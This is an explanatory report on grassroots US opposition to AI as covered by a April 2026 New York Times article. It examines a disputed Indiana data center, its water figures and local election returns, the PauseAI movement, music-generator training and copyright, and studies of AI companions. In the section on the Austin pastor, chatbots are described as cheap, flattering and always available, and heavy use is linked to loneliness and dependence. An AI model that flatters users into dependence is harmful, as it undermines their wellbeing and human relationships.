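# Grassroots AI critics in the United States and the New York Times report of April 2026

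## What the New York Times reported in April 2026

Grassroots opposition to artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States is a loose collection of local campaigns, petitions, church discussions and lawsuits. Critics object variously to data centers that technology companies want to build near farms and houses, the use of copyrighted songs to train AI models, and chatbots that stand in for a friend or spouse. On April 27, 2026, the New York Times covered several of these campaigns in an article by Tripp Mickle, "From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum" (hereafter the Times report). Other newspapers, including the Miami Herald, reprinted it under licence.

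Mickle normally covers the companies that these people complain about. Roush (2025) announced in *Mickle to take on Google/Alphabet beat at NY Times* that Mickle would cover Google and, for the time being, continue covering Apple. Mickle had by then worked for three years at the Times and eight at the Wall Street Journal.

The article opens with three cases. Michael Grayston, an evangelical pastor in Austin, Texas, took up the subject after hearing that a friend's relationship with an AI companion (a chatbot designed to act as a friend or romantic partner) had nearly destroyed a marriage. Jack Gardner, a rock bassist in Boise, Idaho, discovered that AI had made songs with copyrighted music. He and his wife Cathryn, a school band teacher, started a local group to call for AI legislation. In Wolcott, Indiana, the farmers Bart and Amy Snyder learned of plans for a data center 300 yards from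 their house and set out to unseat three county officials who had backed it. None of the five had been politically active before.

### The shared grievance

In Mickle's account, the critics share a belief that technology companies care more about making money from AI than about what it does to regular people. They expect AI to enrich Silicon Valley's ultrawealthy and leave the middle and working classes worse off. They want regulation, or at least a public debate, before AI becomes entrenched in American life, and they believe that people in Washington, above all President Donald Trump, are protecting the industry. Many of them reject the name Luddite, which is now an insult for someone who fears new technology.

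The complaint about billionaires is in Mickle's own words, and nobody quoted in the Times report makes it. Bart Snyder talks about joining forces with anyone who opposes data centers, Grayston asks for "common-sense regulation", and Cathryn Gardner describes how passionate Boise's artists are. Mickle may well have heard the complaint from all of them, since reporters often condense interviews this way. But while the report shows that Snyder fears for his fishing pond, readers must rely on Mickle's summary for what Snyder thinks about the distribution of wealth.

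Mickle illustrates the movement's political range with Steve Bannon, the right-wing populist and former Trump adviser, and Bernie Sanders, the progressive senator from Vermont. Sanders told the Times that one might expect a massive debate in Congress about a technology that will affect everyone, but that "There has been minimal, minimal discussion." The article quotes Bannon from a January podcast, *The Last Invention*: "There's not clarity, there's not transparency, and there's certainly not accountability." Bannon added that this explained the "building anger of working-class people", but his remark is not enough evidence for a claim about other people's opinions.

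Sanders put the economic complaint more bluntly in *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, an opinion piece for Fox News that accused "AI oligarchs" of wanting to replace workers altogether. Sanders and Bannon agree less on remedies than on the complaint, and the local critics differ even more, so "regulation" only loosely describes what they all want. At Stanford University, Sanders called for policy to "slow this thing down", according to Gambino's *'Slow this thing down'* in the Guardian. Bannon and more than 60 allies asked the president in May to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026). Among the local critics, the Gardners' group belongs to PauseAI, a nonprofit that seeks to halt AI development, while the Snyders want to stop one building.

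Mickle also suggests why the mood turned. The industry's own leaders had warned for years that AI could go badly wrong, as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told lawmakers in 2023. People also remember their experience with social media. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube responsible for an addictive product that harmed a young user, and a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from sexual predators. Technology companies were also cutting staff, and the number of US tech jobs fell by about 150,000 from 2022 through 2025. Mickle writes that the cuts feed a perception that AI is gutting the industry's workforce, but he does not attribute the decline to AI.

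Copies of the article carry different dates. Its web address, shown in PulseAugur's aggregator entry *US citizens demand AI regulation amid growing backlash across the country*, contains 2026/04/27. Some reposts are dated April 29, and an excerpt on the social-work site Information for Practice, *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026), is dated April 30. The print version ran on page A18 under another headline. Time references in the syndicated text are unreliable. The Miami Herald copy dates a Molotov cocktail attack on Altman's home to "last month", though the attack happened in April. It also describes PauseAI as expanding to 30 local groups "last year", up from five in 2025, which makes more sense if the growth came in 2026.

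### What a data center is, and why AI needs so many

The Snyders told Mickle that they had not known what a data center was until they discovered one was coming to their neighborhood. A data center is a building or campus full of computers that store and process data for people elsewhere. The United States has more than 5,000, according to *Data Centers and Cloud Computing* (2026), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. Many have nothing to do with AI and instead hold websites, email, shared files and streaming video.

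A data center for AI differs from an ordinary one mainly in its chips. Ordinary computing runs on general-purpose processors that work through tasks in sequence. AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. An advanced GPU can draw up to 1,000 watts, about four times as much as a typical general-purpose data-center processor. All of that electricity turns into heat, which the building has to remove. Roughly half of a data center's power goes to the computing equipment and another 40% to cooling, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026).

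Analysts call the largest data centers hyperscale. The usual threshold is 5,000 servers, 10,000 square feet and a power draw above 100 megawatts. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) calculates that 100 megawatts would supply about 80,000 American households. If half of that power reaches the computing equipment and each GPU uses a kilowatt, a 100-megawatt site could run at most 50,000 GPUs. Some projects now exceed 1,000 megawatts.

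Developers use the chips for training and inference. In training, a model learns from its training data, the text, music and images that its makers feed it. Inference is running the finished model each time somebody uses it. Researchers have found that certain models get better as their makers increase the size of the model, the amount of data and the amount of computing, a pattern known as scaling laws. A company that wants a better model therefore buys more computing, and it needs still more for inference if the model attracts users. According to the Congressional Research Service, companies also have a commercial motive, because they believe that whoever controls the infrastructure will dominate the market. Investors have announced money for building or expanding over 1,000 data centers, and analysts expected the five largest cloud companies to commit about $4.6 trillion to AI between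 2022 and 2030.

Data centers used 4.7% of US electricity in 2024, and Lawson and colleagues cite a Department of Energy study that projects between 9.5% and 15.3% for 2030. Some analysts think such projections are too high because developers will not build everything they announce. An industry research institute estimated in 2024 that AI accounted for only 10% to 20% of data centers' energy use, though that share has surely grown since.

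Most data center developers prefer to buy power from the local utility, over the same lines that serve everybody else, so a family that has never used a chatbot can share a grid with a data center that runs one. New power plants and lines usually take several years longer to build than the data center they are for.

### The replies from the White House and Nvidia

Davis Ingle, a White House spokesperson, answered the critics in the Times report by saying that the administration's policy is "to sustain American A.I. dominance" for the sake of national security and the economy. His reply did not address who gets the money. Mickle also cites two documents from March 2026 that are closer to the critics' concerns: a policy framework that calls on AI services to protect children, and a proclamation in which Trump declared that technology companies "must pay for the full cost" of the energy and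 infrastructure their data centers need.

The White House's AI framework is a set of nonbinding recommendations to Congress, as Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) explain for the law firm Holland & Knight in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The White House includes child safety among its priorities, but it also cautions against open-ended liability and a patchwork of state rules, and favors federal law that would override some state laws. In *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, the Georgetown University research center CSET dates the framework's release to March 20 and notes that the White House asks Congress for legislation more explicitly than it did in earlier AI documents.

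*Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (Trump, 2026) records that seven leading companies, which it does not name, accepted a pledge on March 4. They are to "voluntarily negotiate" separate rates with utilities and state governments, and to pay for new infrastructure whether or not they use the electricity. The payment requirement would protect ratepayers, the customers who pay a regulated utility's bills, once a utility wrote it into a contract. The proclamation sets no penalty for a company that fails to keep the pledge.

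These documents give some support to the belief that Washington protects the industry, particularly in the wish to override state laws. But the White House had evidently noticed the complaints about children and electricity bills before the article appeared.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, the world's most valuable publicly traded company, makes the optimistic case in the article. He says that AI will help people do their jobs better and will not replace them, and Mickle quotes two sentences of his from January, "More jobs will be created" and "Living will be more affordable." Huang was talking about robots at a session with journalists in Las Vegas, which Malay Mail (2026) dates to January 6. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says robots could be 'AI immigrants'* gives the fuller wording, in which the jobs and the affordability depend on a healthy economy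 and low inflation. Huang then adds, "All of that's going to come with AI." The remark was offhand and included no number or date, so nobody could check it as a forecast.

Huang made the argument more fully at the World Economic Forum in Davos later that month. According to *'Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History'*, NVIDIA's account of the session, he distinguished a job's purpose from its tasks. A radiologist's purpose is to diagnose disease and help patients, and studying scans is one of the tasks involved. If AI speeds up the scans, radiologists can see more patients and hospitals want more radiologists, whose numbers have in fact risen. Huang expected the same in nursing, where paperwork takes nearly half the working day, and pointed to the electricians, plumbers and steelworkers employed in the construction boom.

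The argument holds only if demand grows faster than each worker's output. If a hospital has a fixed number of scans to read, it needs fewer people when each of them reads faster. Huang has conceded part of this, and his picture is harsher than the one in the Times. Fore (2026), in *The job market is broken*, reported for Fortune that Huang told Time magazine that "some jobs will disappear" and that people who do not use AI will lose their jobs to people who do.

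More jobs would not address the critics' shared grievance, because the owners of AI companies could still collect most of the gains. Larry Fink of the investment firm BlackRock, who interviewed Huang at Davos, came closest to the critics' point when he said that ordinary savers and pensioners need a share in the growth or they will "feel left out".

### What a reporter's portraits can prove

Mickle's portraits record what such people say and prove that they exist. This matters because the industry has dismissed the backlash as the work of "doomers", who fear that AI could destroy humanity, and NIMBYs, who object to anything built in their backyard. A pastor worried about a marriage disproves the claim that every critic is one or the other, but he is not evidence against the claim that most of them are. The labels do fit some people in the article, though that doesn't make them wrong. The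 Snyders are fighting a building near their backyard, and the Gardners joined a group that wants AI development halted.

The Times report does not establish how many such people there are. Mickle does not explain how he found his subjects, and he may have looked specifically for political newcomers opposed to AI. The report includes no farmer who was glad to have a data center nearby and no musician who likes composing with AI. The headline describes momentum and Cathryn Gardner "exponential growth", but the Boise group had 10 volunteers and 500 signatures on a petition. The article's only broad measure is a Quinnipiac University poll in which 55% of adults saw AI as a force for harm.

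A portrait of a sincere critic also cannot establish that the critic's complaint is true. Mickle reports that Bart Snyder grew alarmed after learning that the Wolcott project would use more than 4 million gallons of water a day, but gives no source for the figure. The Congressional Research Service cites an International Energy Agency estimate of about 530,000 gallons a day for a 100-megawatt data center, of which only 190,000 are consumed on site. The Wolcott figure could still be right for a much bigger campus, or it could be a maximum rather than an average.

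Mickle discloses in the article that the Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement of news content related to AI systems, and that both companies deny the claims. The Gardners' complaint about copyrighted music is similar to the newspaper's own case, so the Times has a financial interest in one of the three grievances it chose to open with. This is a reason for some caution about the article's selection and emphasis, but it gives little reason to doubt the quotations. Mickle also included facts that embarrass the critics, such as the wealthy donors behind some of the groups that newcomers find.

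Measuring how common the critics' view is requires polls with representative samples. Donor and campaign-finance records can show who organizes and pays for the groups, and how independent the local ones are of national ones. Utility bills, tax records and wage data can help show whether the costs fall where the critics say they do, and election returns can help show whether any of this changes votes.

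## The data center dispute in Wolcott, Indiana

Wolcott is a farming town of 952 people in White County, in northwestern Indiana. Bart Snyder grows row crops there and keeps 30 beef calves. Almost four months before the Times report, a magazine for farmers published *This Land Is Their Land* (Nargi, 2026), a more detailed account of his quarrel with local officials. Nargi reported that Amazon was scouting a 330-acre site about 1,000 feet from one of Snyder's farm properties. In the Times, Mickle put the data center 300 yards (900 feet) from the Snyders' home and did not name a company.

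### The rezoning and the lawsuit

Officials had already approved the project when the Snyders heard of it. According to Nargi, the approval rezoned the land from farmland to industrial. Rezoning changes what an owner may build, but the owner still needs permits to build it.

To rezone land in White County, the owner applies to the Area Plan Commission, which holds a public hearing and makes a recommendation to the elected body that decides. The commission's *Rezone Application 2026* (2026) sets each filing deadline 26 days before the monthly hearing. A farmer who overlooked one public notice could easily learn of a rezoning only after the vote. An unsuccessful applicant must wait a year before applying again.

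Snyder sued to halt the project. Nargi describes the defendants as the town's commissioner and the members of its redevelopment committee, and says all of them had signed non-disclosure agreements. The titles are slightly inaccurate, since commissioners in Indiana are county officials and towns elect councils. Nargi may have meant a county commissioner, which would better match the "three county officials" in the Times report, but neither reporter says that Snyder sued the same people he later tried to unseat.

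An official who has signed a non-disclosure agreement may be unable to tell residents who wants the land or how much water the buyer needs. Landowners often sign them too. Bryce Gustafson of the Citizens Action Coalition, an Indiana environmental group, told Nargi that companies don't want sellers "knowing that maybe the next project down the way is getting double." The secrecy may also have helped Snyder in court, because Indiana judges generally treat a rezoning as a legislative decision and overturn it only if it was arbitrary or if officials broke the required procedure. A complaint about process therefore tends to do better than one about wells. Neither Nargi nor Mickle reports a ruling.

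Snyder's main worry was water, but he told Nargi he had others. He grinds and dispenses cattle feed with electric machinery and feared that the price of power would jump. He pointed out that data centers store large amounts of diesel for their emergency generators, and that Wolcott has a volunteer fire department. "We don't have anything to fight a fire like that," he said. He also said that nobody knows what constant fan noise does to livestock. Most of these objections would apply equally to a large factory, and Nargi quotes nothing from him about AI itself.

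### Amazon and Blue Ladder

Blue Ladder Development has since proposed a data center campus in Wolcott. The industry directory Data Center Map dates the proposal to July 2026 and lists the campus as planned. Its entry, *Wolcott Data Center Campus*, describes a 322-acre site near US Highway 24 with four data halls of 327,612 square feet each, an office building and a warehouse. According to the description, which reads like the developer's own publicity, Blue Ladder would pay for its own infrastructure, including power, seek no subsidies, and keep noise below 50 decibels at neighboring houses.

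This may be the site that Amazon was scouting. The acreage is nearly identical, and two separate campuses of that size would be surprising outside a town of 952 people. Developers also commonly assemble land and secure its zoning before a technology company signs on as tenant. Northwest Indiana Business Magazine's *Officials approve Jasper County Amazon data center* covers an Amazon project in the neighboring county and mentions the company's 2025 announcement that it planned to invest $15 billion in data centers in northern Indiana.

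On the other hand, Nargi does not mention Blue Ladder, and the directory entry does not mention Amazon. The rezoning also came at least six months before the directory's date for the proposal. That date could be when the compilers noticed the proposal, and they were not especially careful, since they put Wolcott in Iowa in the address line. The land is most likely the same, but it is much less certain that Amazon was ever Blue Ladder's intended tenant.

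If the two are one project, neither Snyder's lawsuit nor his election campaign had stopped it by July. Reports of a ban in "White County" are about counties of the same name in other states. The UC Now's *White County Passes Indefinite Ban On Data Centers* (2026) is about White County, Tennessee, and WRUL's *Twelve Month Moratorium Approved for White County* is about White County, Illinois.

### Evaporative and dry cooling

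The water dispute depends on how the data center would get rid of its heat. In a typical large data center, air or liquid carries heat away from the chips and passes it to water circulating in pipes. That water then releases the heat outdoors, in one of two main ways.

With evaporative cooling, pumps send the warm water to a cooling tower. The tower sprays it over a large surface while fans pull air past. A small part of the water evaporates and takes heat with it, and the cooler remainder flows back into the building. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so the operator regularly drains some of the remaining water and adds fresh water to replace what was drained and what evaporated.

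Dry cooling keeps the water inside pipes, so none of it evaporates. The water runs through finned coils outdoors while fans blow air over them, much as in a car radiator. Outdoor air cannot cool the water below the air's own temperature, although evaporation can, especially on a dry day. In hot weather a dry-cooled site may therefore need electric chillers, which work like large refrigerators, and its fans have to move more air. The site uses less water but more electricity, and it is often noisier. Many power plants evaporate water to generate the extra electricity, which offsets part of the water saving. Chips that can run with warm coolant reduce the extra electricity use because the chillers run less often.

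Developers often use the phrase "closed loop" without specifying which cooling system they mean. Local officials tend to use it for any system that takes little water. In InkFreeNews' *Kosciusko Officials, Locals, Tech Professionals Weigh In On Data Centers* (2025), the plan director of Kosciusko County, Indiana, feared that an open system could lower the aquifer and affect wells, but said a closed one needs "a big upfront chunk" of water and then mostly recirculates it. Hut 8 promises on its page about an Illinois project, *Logan Prairie Data Center*, that the same water will last four to seven years. But a data center can circulate water in a closed loop indoors and still evaporate other water in a tower outside, so the term "dry-cooled" in Blue Ladder's description is more informative.

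### Testing the figure of 4 million gallons

In the Times report, Mickle writes that the Wolcott project would use more than 4 million gallons of water a day, or about 1.46 billion a year, but does not give a source or specify the type of cooling. Snyder's calves each drink 15 gallons a day, so the same water would supply more than 260,000 calves. Nargi did not use this figure in her January article, which instead gives a general estimate that a hyperscale data center can use upwards of 8 million gallons a year. The Wolcott project would use that much in two days if Mickle's figure is right.

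The larger figure, 4 million gallons a day, roughly corresponds to a campus of a little over 400 megawatts if evaporation removes all the heat, or somewhat less if the figure includes the water that operators drain off. Evaporating a gallon of water absorbs about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, and one megawatt of equipment gives off 24,000 kilowatt-hours a day, so a cooling tower would evaporate just under 10,000 gallons a day per megawatt. Spread over Blue Ladder's four halls, 400 megawatts is about 300 watts per square foot, which is high for ordinary computing but believable for halls full of AI chips.

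Most data centers do not evaporate water at full rate all year. The International Energy Agency estimate cited earlier, 190,000 gallons a day consumed on site for every 100 megawatts, is about a fifth of the theoretical rate. At that rate, Wolcott's campus would need roughly 2,100 megawatts to consume 4 million gallons a day, far more than most projects. The 4 million figure therefore looks more like a peak, or a maximum requested from a water supplier, than an average.

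None of this applies to the campus that Blue Ladder describes. According to Data Center Map, it would use closed-loop, dry cooling, need no wells, and use about as much water as a regular office building. An office with 200 workers uses perhaps 3,000 gallons a day. The two accounts of the Wolcott project's water use therefore differ by a factor of more than a thousand, too much for exaggeration on either side to explain. Either they describe different designs or one of them is wrong.

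Blue Ladder may have switched to dry cooling after the protests, or the figure of 4 million gallons may never have described its plans. Either way, Snyder's fear was reasonable if he had been given the larger number and officials were barred from discussing the details. Whether even 4 million gallons a day would have turned his pond into a crater depends on where the water came from and the geology between the wells and the pond.

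A developer's promise of dry cooling protects the neighbors only if somebody can enforce it. Kiley Blalock, who farms in Henry County, Indiana, and opposes a 585-acre data center beside her land, told Nargi about similar assurances there: "But there's nothing binding them to that." A directory entry does not bind the company the way a condition in the zoning approval or a signed development agreement would.

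### White County's standards for data centers

White County tightened its zoning rules while the dispute was developing. The county already had standards for data centers, and in November 2025 its plan commission held a hearing on an amendment known as A86. The summary in the White County Area Plan Commission's *Amendment to the White County Indiana Zoning Control Ordinance* (2025) lists larger setbacks from property lines, new rules for screening (usually trees or earth banks that hide the buildings), fencing and lighting, "educational safety training", and property value guarantees. Such guarantees typically require the developer to compensate neighbors who have to sell their homes for less. The summary does not define the safety training, but if it means training for local firefighters, it would answer one of Snyder's complaints.

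The town council of Chalmers adopted the amendment the same month. Other places had to decide for themselves. *Amendment to Zoning Ordinance #A89* (Kyburz, 2026) describes the procedure for a later amendment on renewable energy. Jenilynne Kyburz, the plan commission's executive director, sent that amendment to the county commissioners, the Monticello city council and six town councils, including Wolcott's. Each had 90 days to vote, and the amendment would take effect wherever officials did not act. A86 was subject to the same state law, so by about mid-February 2026 it should have been in force everywhere that officials had not rejected it.

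The summary gives no distances, so readers cannot tell from it whether a building 300 yards from a house would comply. It is also unclear whether A86 covers the Wolcott project, because Indiana generally judges a permit application by the rules in force when the applicant filed it. A developer who applied before the amendment might keep the old setbacks.

A86, White County's amendment, is mild by Indiana standards. *Over half of Indiana counties now restrict data centers* (Cassel, 2026) describes policies that range from outright bans to ordinances on where companies may build. A86 allows data centers but is meant to make them less disruptive to people nearby, which is less than Snyder wants.

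### The Republican primary of May 2026

The Times report appeared eight days before Indiana's primary election on May 5. Snyder had by then paid for his campaign against the three officials. White County, Indiana's *Election Summary Report* (2026) contains the election-night totals from all 19 precincts. Three Republican races for the county's governing bodies had more than one candidate:

- Commissioner, district 3: Jim Bolen 2,330, Michael Smolek 1,354
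- County council, district 2: Craig Stevenson 511, James Annis 273
- County council, district 3: Judy Feldbusch 460, Raymond Kramer 411

Snyder targeted three officials and three seats were contested, so the officials Snyder brought down may well be Smolek, Annis and Kramer. The returns do not establish this, because they do not mark incumbents or give the candidates' views on data centers, and Mickle does not name Snyder's targets. Snyder may instead have targeted all three members of the board of commissioners, in which case voters could have removed only one of them in May. David Davis, the board's president in April according to Kyburz, was not on the ballot.

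The county council's role further complicates the match, because the council mainly handles the budget and taxes and normally has no vote on a rezoning. A council member could still have supported the project, for example by favoring a tax incentive.

The results by precinct are more informative. Wolcott lies in Princeton Township, with West Point and Round Grove townships to the south. The table uses White County, Indiana's *Precinct Summary Report* (2026) to compare these three townships with the rest of the county. As a check, it also includes another race, the Republican primary for superior court judge, in which Ashley Federer narrowly beat Robert Little.

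| Precinct | Bolen | Smolek | Bolen's share | Federer's share | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton | 266 | 27 | 90.8% | 82.1% | 34.5% |
| West Point | 75 | 10 | 88.2% | 68.3% | 37.8% |
| Round Grove | 34 | 6 | 85.0% | 67.5% | 23.5% |
| Other 16 precincts | 1,955 | 1,311 | 59.9% | 48.6% | 25.7% |
| Whole county | 2,330 | 1,354 | 63.2% | 51.9% | 26.4% |

Nine in ten Republican voters around Wolcott chose Bolen, and West Point and Princeton had the highest turnout in the county. If Bolen was the candidate who opposed the data center, these results are consistent with a local revolt against it. The judge's race makes that explanation less certain, because Federer ran 33 points better in Princeton than in the other 16 precincts, a slightly bigger gap than Bolen's 31. Princeton evidently votes as a bloc for reasons that may be unrelated to data centers, such as a candidate's local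 ties. Bolen's advantage was clearly larger than Federer's in West Point and Round Grove, which fits the data center explanation better, but only 125 people voted in the commissioner race in those two precincts.

Bolen would also have won without any of those precincts. He led by 644 votes in the other 16, although Smolek carried five of them. If Smolek lost the nomination because of the data center, the voters who decided it live miles from the site, and they may have had other reasons for their choice.

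The three western precincts are in council district 1, where Steven Christopher had no Republican opponent. The people nearest to the project therefore could not vote in districts 2 and 3, where Annis and Kramer lost. Kramer lost by only 49 votes, winning two of the five precincts in that race and tying in a third.

No Democrat filed for the commissioner's seat or for council district 3, which made Bolen and Feldbusch strong favorites for November. Stevenson faced a Democrat, Evan Hatter, who had received 92 votes in an uncontested primary. Even if opponents of the data center had won every race, their victories would not have cancelled the project automatically, since a rezoning remains valid until a court overturns it or officials vote to change it.

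### Who gains in Wolcott

Wolcott only partly fits the shared grievance, because some of the money would stay in the neighborhood. Blalock told Nargi that Indiana farmland was already selling for about $15,000 an acre before data center developers arrived. At that price, 322 acres would be worth $4.8 million. Wendy Reigel, an activist who defeated a data center near her house in Chesterton, Indiana, guessed that developers pay $20,000 to $90,000 an acre. At $40,000 an acre, the same land would bring $12.9 million. Blue Ladder also promises about 1,000 construction jobs, an unspecified number of permanent jobs and lower property taxes.

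Neighbors who did not sell would bear the harms, and this part of the grievance fits Snyder well. If well levels dropped or the fans kept his cattle awake, he would have no share of the sale price to compensate him. But his loss would come partly from another local landowner's deal. Nargi found the same tension elsewhere. A Michigan farmer who sold for an "astronomical" sum said his neighbors no longer wave at him, while a Kentucky farmer turned down $8 million.

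Gustafson's group was tracking more than 40 data centers in Indiana, most of them in farming areas like Wolcott. Snyder himself is probably less typical, since few farmers would pay for both a lawsuit and an election campaign, and that is likely part of why two national reporters wrote about him. Some of his neighbors may see the matter differently. Nargi notes that farmers often have most of their wealth in their land and few other savings, so accepting a developer's offer can be their best way to fund retirement.

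## The Boise musicians and the Austin pastor

Jack and Cathryn Gardner object to software trained on other people's songs, and Michael Grayston objects to software that people confide in when they might have called a friend. Neither complaint is about a building that a county board could vote to stop. All three turned to organizations already working on AI, though the one the Gardners chose is mainly concerned with a different issue.

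### What PauseAI asks for

PauseAI began in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, according to Goldman's Fortune article *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). The Gardners belong to PauseAI US, a separate nonprofit led by Holly Elmore, though the Times report does not distinguish the two. PauseAI US gets some of its money from effective altruism (EA), a philosophy and donor network that tries to do the most good per dollar. But Elmore writes in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that PauseAI "is not an EA organization".

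Both groups want an international treaty to halt work on frontier AI (the most capable models) until it is safe to continue. PauseAI argues that no country or company will give up its competitive advantage for long while its rivals carry on. PauseAI US expects to have most of its influence on measures short of a treaty, because demanding a full pause makes milder safety laws easier to pass.

In April 2026 the American group held a four-day conference in Washington. Its announcement, *PauseCon US*, gave the purpose as "To prevent AI from destroying the world" and to have fun. One participant writes in *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* that an organizer had scheduled meetings with congressional staff for at least 60 people. The volunteers asked for a treaty and for public statements about the risk of human extinction. As a compromise, they asked for support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill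 from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) explains that the bill would require developers to disclose information about their AI systems.

None of these requests is about copyright. The treaty that the Gardners' organization wants against more powerful models would leave today's song generators running, so it would do little about the Gardners' original complaint. They may have come to care about both issues.

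PauseAI US rejects violence and lawbreaking, and Elmore told Goldman she expelled the founders of another group, Stop AI, over their plans for illegal protests. Reporters pressed her on this in April because the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home had posted 34 messages on the international group's public chat server. PauseAI said none explicitly called for violence.

The two organizations have since split. The international group withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership, apparently around September 2026, and condemned attacks on people's character. Several readers commenting on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* thought the break was overdue, while others defended Elmore's harsh public criticism of people who work for AI companies. The Gardners' group is on the American side of the split.

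### The Boise group and the count of chapters

PauseAI Boise scheduled its first in-person meeting for December 18, 2025, at a public library. The invitation listed a discussion of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work), help with calling representatives, and snacks. Four months later, the Times reported that the group had 10 volunteers and 500 signatures.

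In early June, PauseAI US's calendar on the events site Luma listed 14 events around the country, nine of them hosted by the Gardners. They planned to collect signatures at music venues and a downtown market, and to host a workshop by the AI Safety Awareness Project on how AI may affect jobs, relationships and crime. PauseAI Boise also advertised a table at the city's Dandelion Festival, with an activity about a world "without superhuman intelligence". The festival notice does not mention music or copyright.

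A signature on such a petition is weak evidence of support for a treaty. An organizer from another chapter told the Washington conference that people would see "AI" on the banner, ask whether the table was for or against it, and sign as soon as they heard "anti-AI".

The Times report is unclear about when PauseAI grew from five local groups to 30, but Boise's group first met in December 2025, so at least some of the growth came that year. The five were probably the total at an earlier point in 2025. The participant at the Washington conference also counted about 30 groups, with a goal of about 75 by the end of 2026. PauseAI US reports "over 50 local groups across 25 states", but these are groups it has founded, and some may no longer meet. Thirty is therefore a reasonable figure for active groups in April. If most are the size of Boise's, they have about 300 volunteers in total.

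### How a music generator learns from recordings

Jack Gardner complains that companies trained their models on copyrighted songs. Commercial music generators such as Suno and Udio publish few technical details, but researchers at Meta described a similar system in *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (Copet, Kreuk, Gat and colleagues, 2023).

A three-minute song at CD quality consists of about 16 million numbers, too many for a model to handle easily. The Meta system first compresses the sound into 200 codes for each second of music, or 36,000 for the whole song. During training, the model receives part of a recording's code and predicts what comes next. Software compares the prediction with the real continuation and slightly adjusts the model's internal settings to make the right answer more likely. After a great many repetitions, the model has learned how drums, chords and melodies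 usually fit together. It also trains on written descriptions of the music, so it learns which sounds go with "slow blues". To make a song from a user's description, it predicts one stretch of code after another, and a decoder turns the result into sound.

The finished model contains settings and no audio files, but it can still memorize passages, particularly from songs that appear many times in the training data. When the three major record companies sued Suno in June 2024, their complaint included examples of output that closely resembled Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode".

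Copet and colleagues trained their model on 20,000 hours of licensed music, which shows that a developer can build a working generator with permission. Suno, by contrast, acknowledged in an August 2024 court filing that it had trained on tens of millions of recordings, or "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. Even 10 million three-minute songs would last 500,000 hours. Mickle does not say whether any of Gardner's songs were among the recordings Suno used.

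### Fair use and the licensing deals

US copyright law lets anyone imitate the sound of a recording, as long as they do not copy the recording itself or the underlying composition. An AI song that only resembles a band's style is therefore usually legal, and musicians have a better case against the copying done during training. AI companies reply that this copying is fair use, an exception that depends partly on how much the new use differs from the original and whether it harms the original's market.

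Two federal judges in California ruled on the question in June 2025, in cases about books, though neither ruling binds other courts. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup decided that training on books the company had bought was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm. He also wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many cases, since a model can flood the market with competing works. Musicians would probably prefer Chhabria's reasoning, because flooding the market is very close to what they complain about.

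Among the record companies, Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both Udio and Suno the following month. The settlements provided for new generators trained on licensed music, and artists could choose whether to take part. These deals suggest that permission to train on music is worth money, which supports the Gardners' complaint. But the money goes first to companies that own large catalogs, and a local band without a major-label contract doesn't automatically get any of it. Independent musicians filed their own proposed class actions against Suno and Udio in 2025.

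How much this costs musicians depends partly on whether people listen to AI music. The streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, typically from bots that play songs to collect royalties. If the same share is fraudulent now, real people playing AI music could account for as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

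AI music has therefore hardly replaced human music on Deezer. But Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so services that promote them may see more listening. Streaming data also don't cover AI music used in advertisements and videos by producers who once would have paid a composer. AI could affect creative workers' incomes considerably more than it affects what people choose to hear.

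### Michael Grayston's opinion piece

Grayston is much less opposed to AI than his inclusion in an article about a backlash suggests. "I am not anti-AI", he writes in his RealClearReligion opinion piece, *Don't Let AI Replace Human Connection* (2026), which begins with him using AI to picture his unfinished house in French country style. He has also used it to plan a fantasy baseball draft.

He worries about loneliness. He argues that social media taught people to confuse vacation photos with friendship, and that AI has accelerated the problem because a chatbot is cheap, flattering and always available, and never requires its user to be vulnerable. He asks readers to phone someone, take them to dinner or go for a walk, and to answer honestly when people ask if they are okay.

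Grayston's piece does not ask Congress or the companies for anything. His call for "common-sense regulation" appears only in the Times report, which gives no details. His piece also leaves out the friend's marriage, though he may have been protecting the couple's privacy. By then he had hosted a discussion at his church with the leader of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a nonprofit with some donors from effective altruism.

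Some of Grayston's evidence is about loneliness in general. The surgeon general's advisory he cites, which found that half of Americans reported loneliness, came out in 2023, only months after ChatGPT's release, so it cannot show that AI made loneliness worse. He also claims more specifically that heavy use "leads to even deeper isolation", and researchers have tested parts of that claim.

### Studies of AI companions

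The largest experiment is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from MIT and OpenAI. They had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. The people who used it most ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But participants decided how much to chat, so a bad month could have made someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot.

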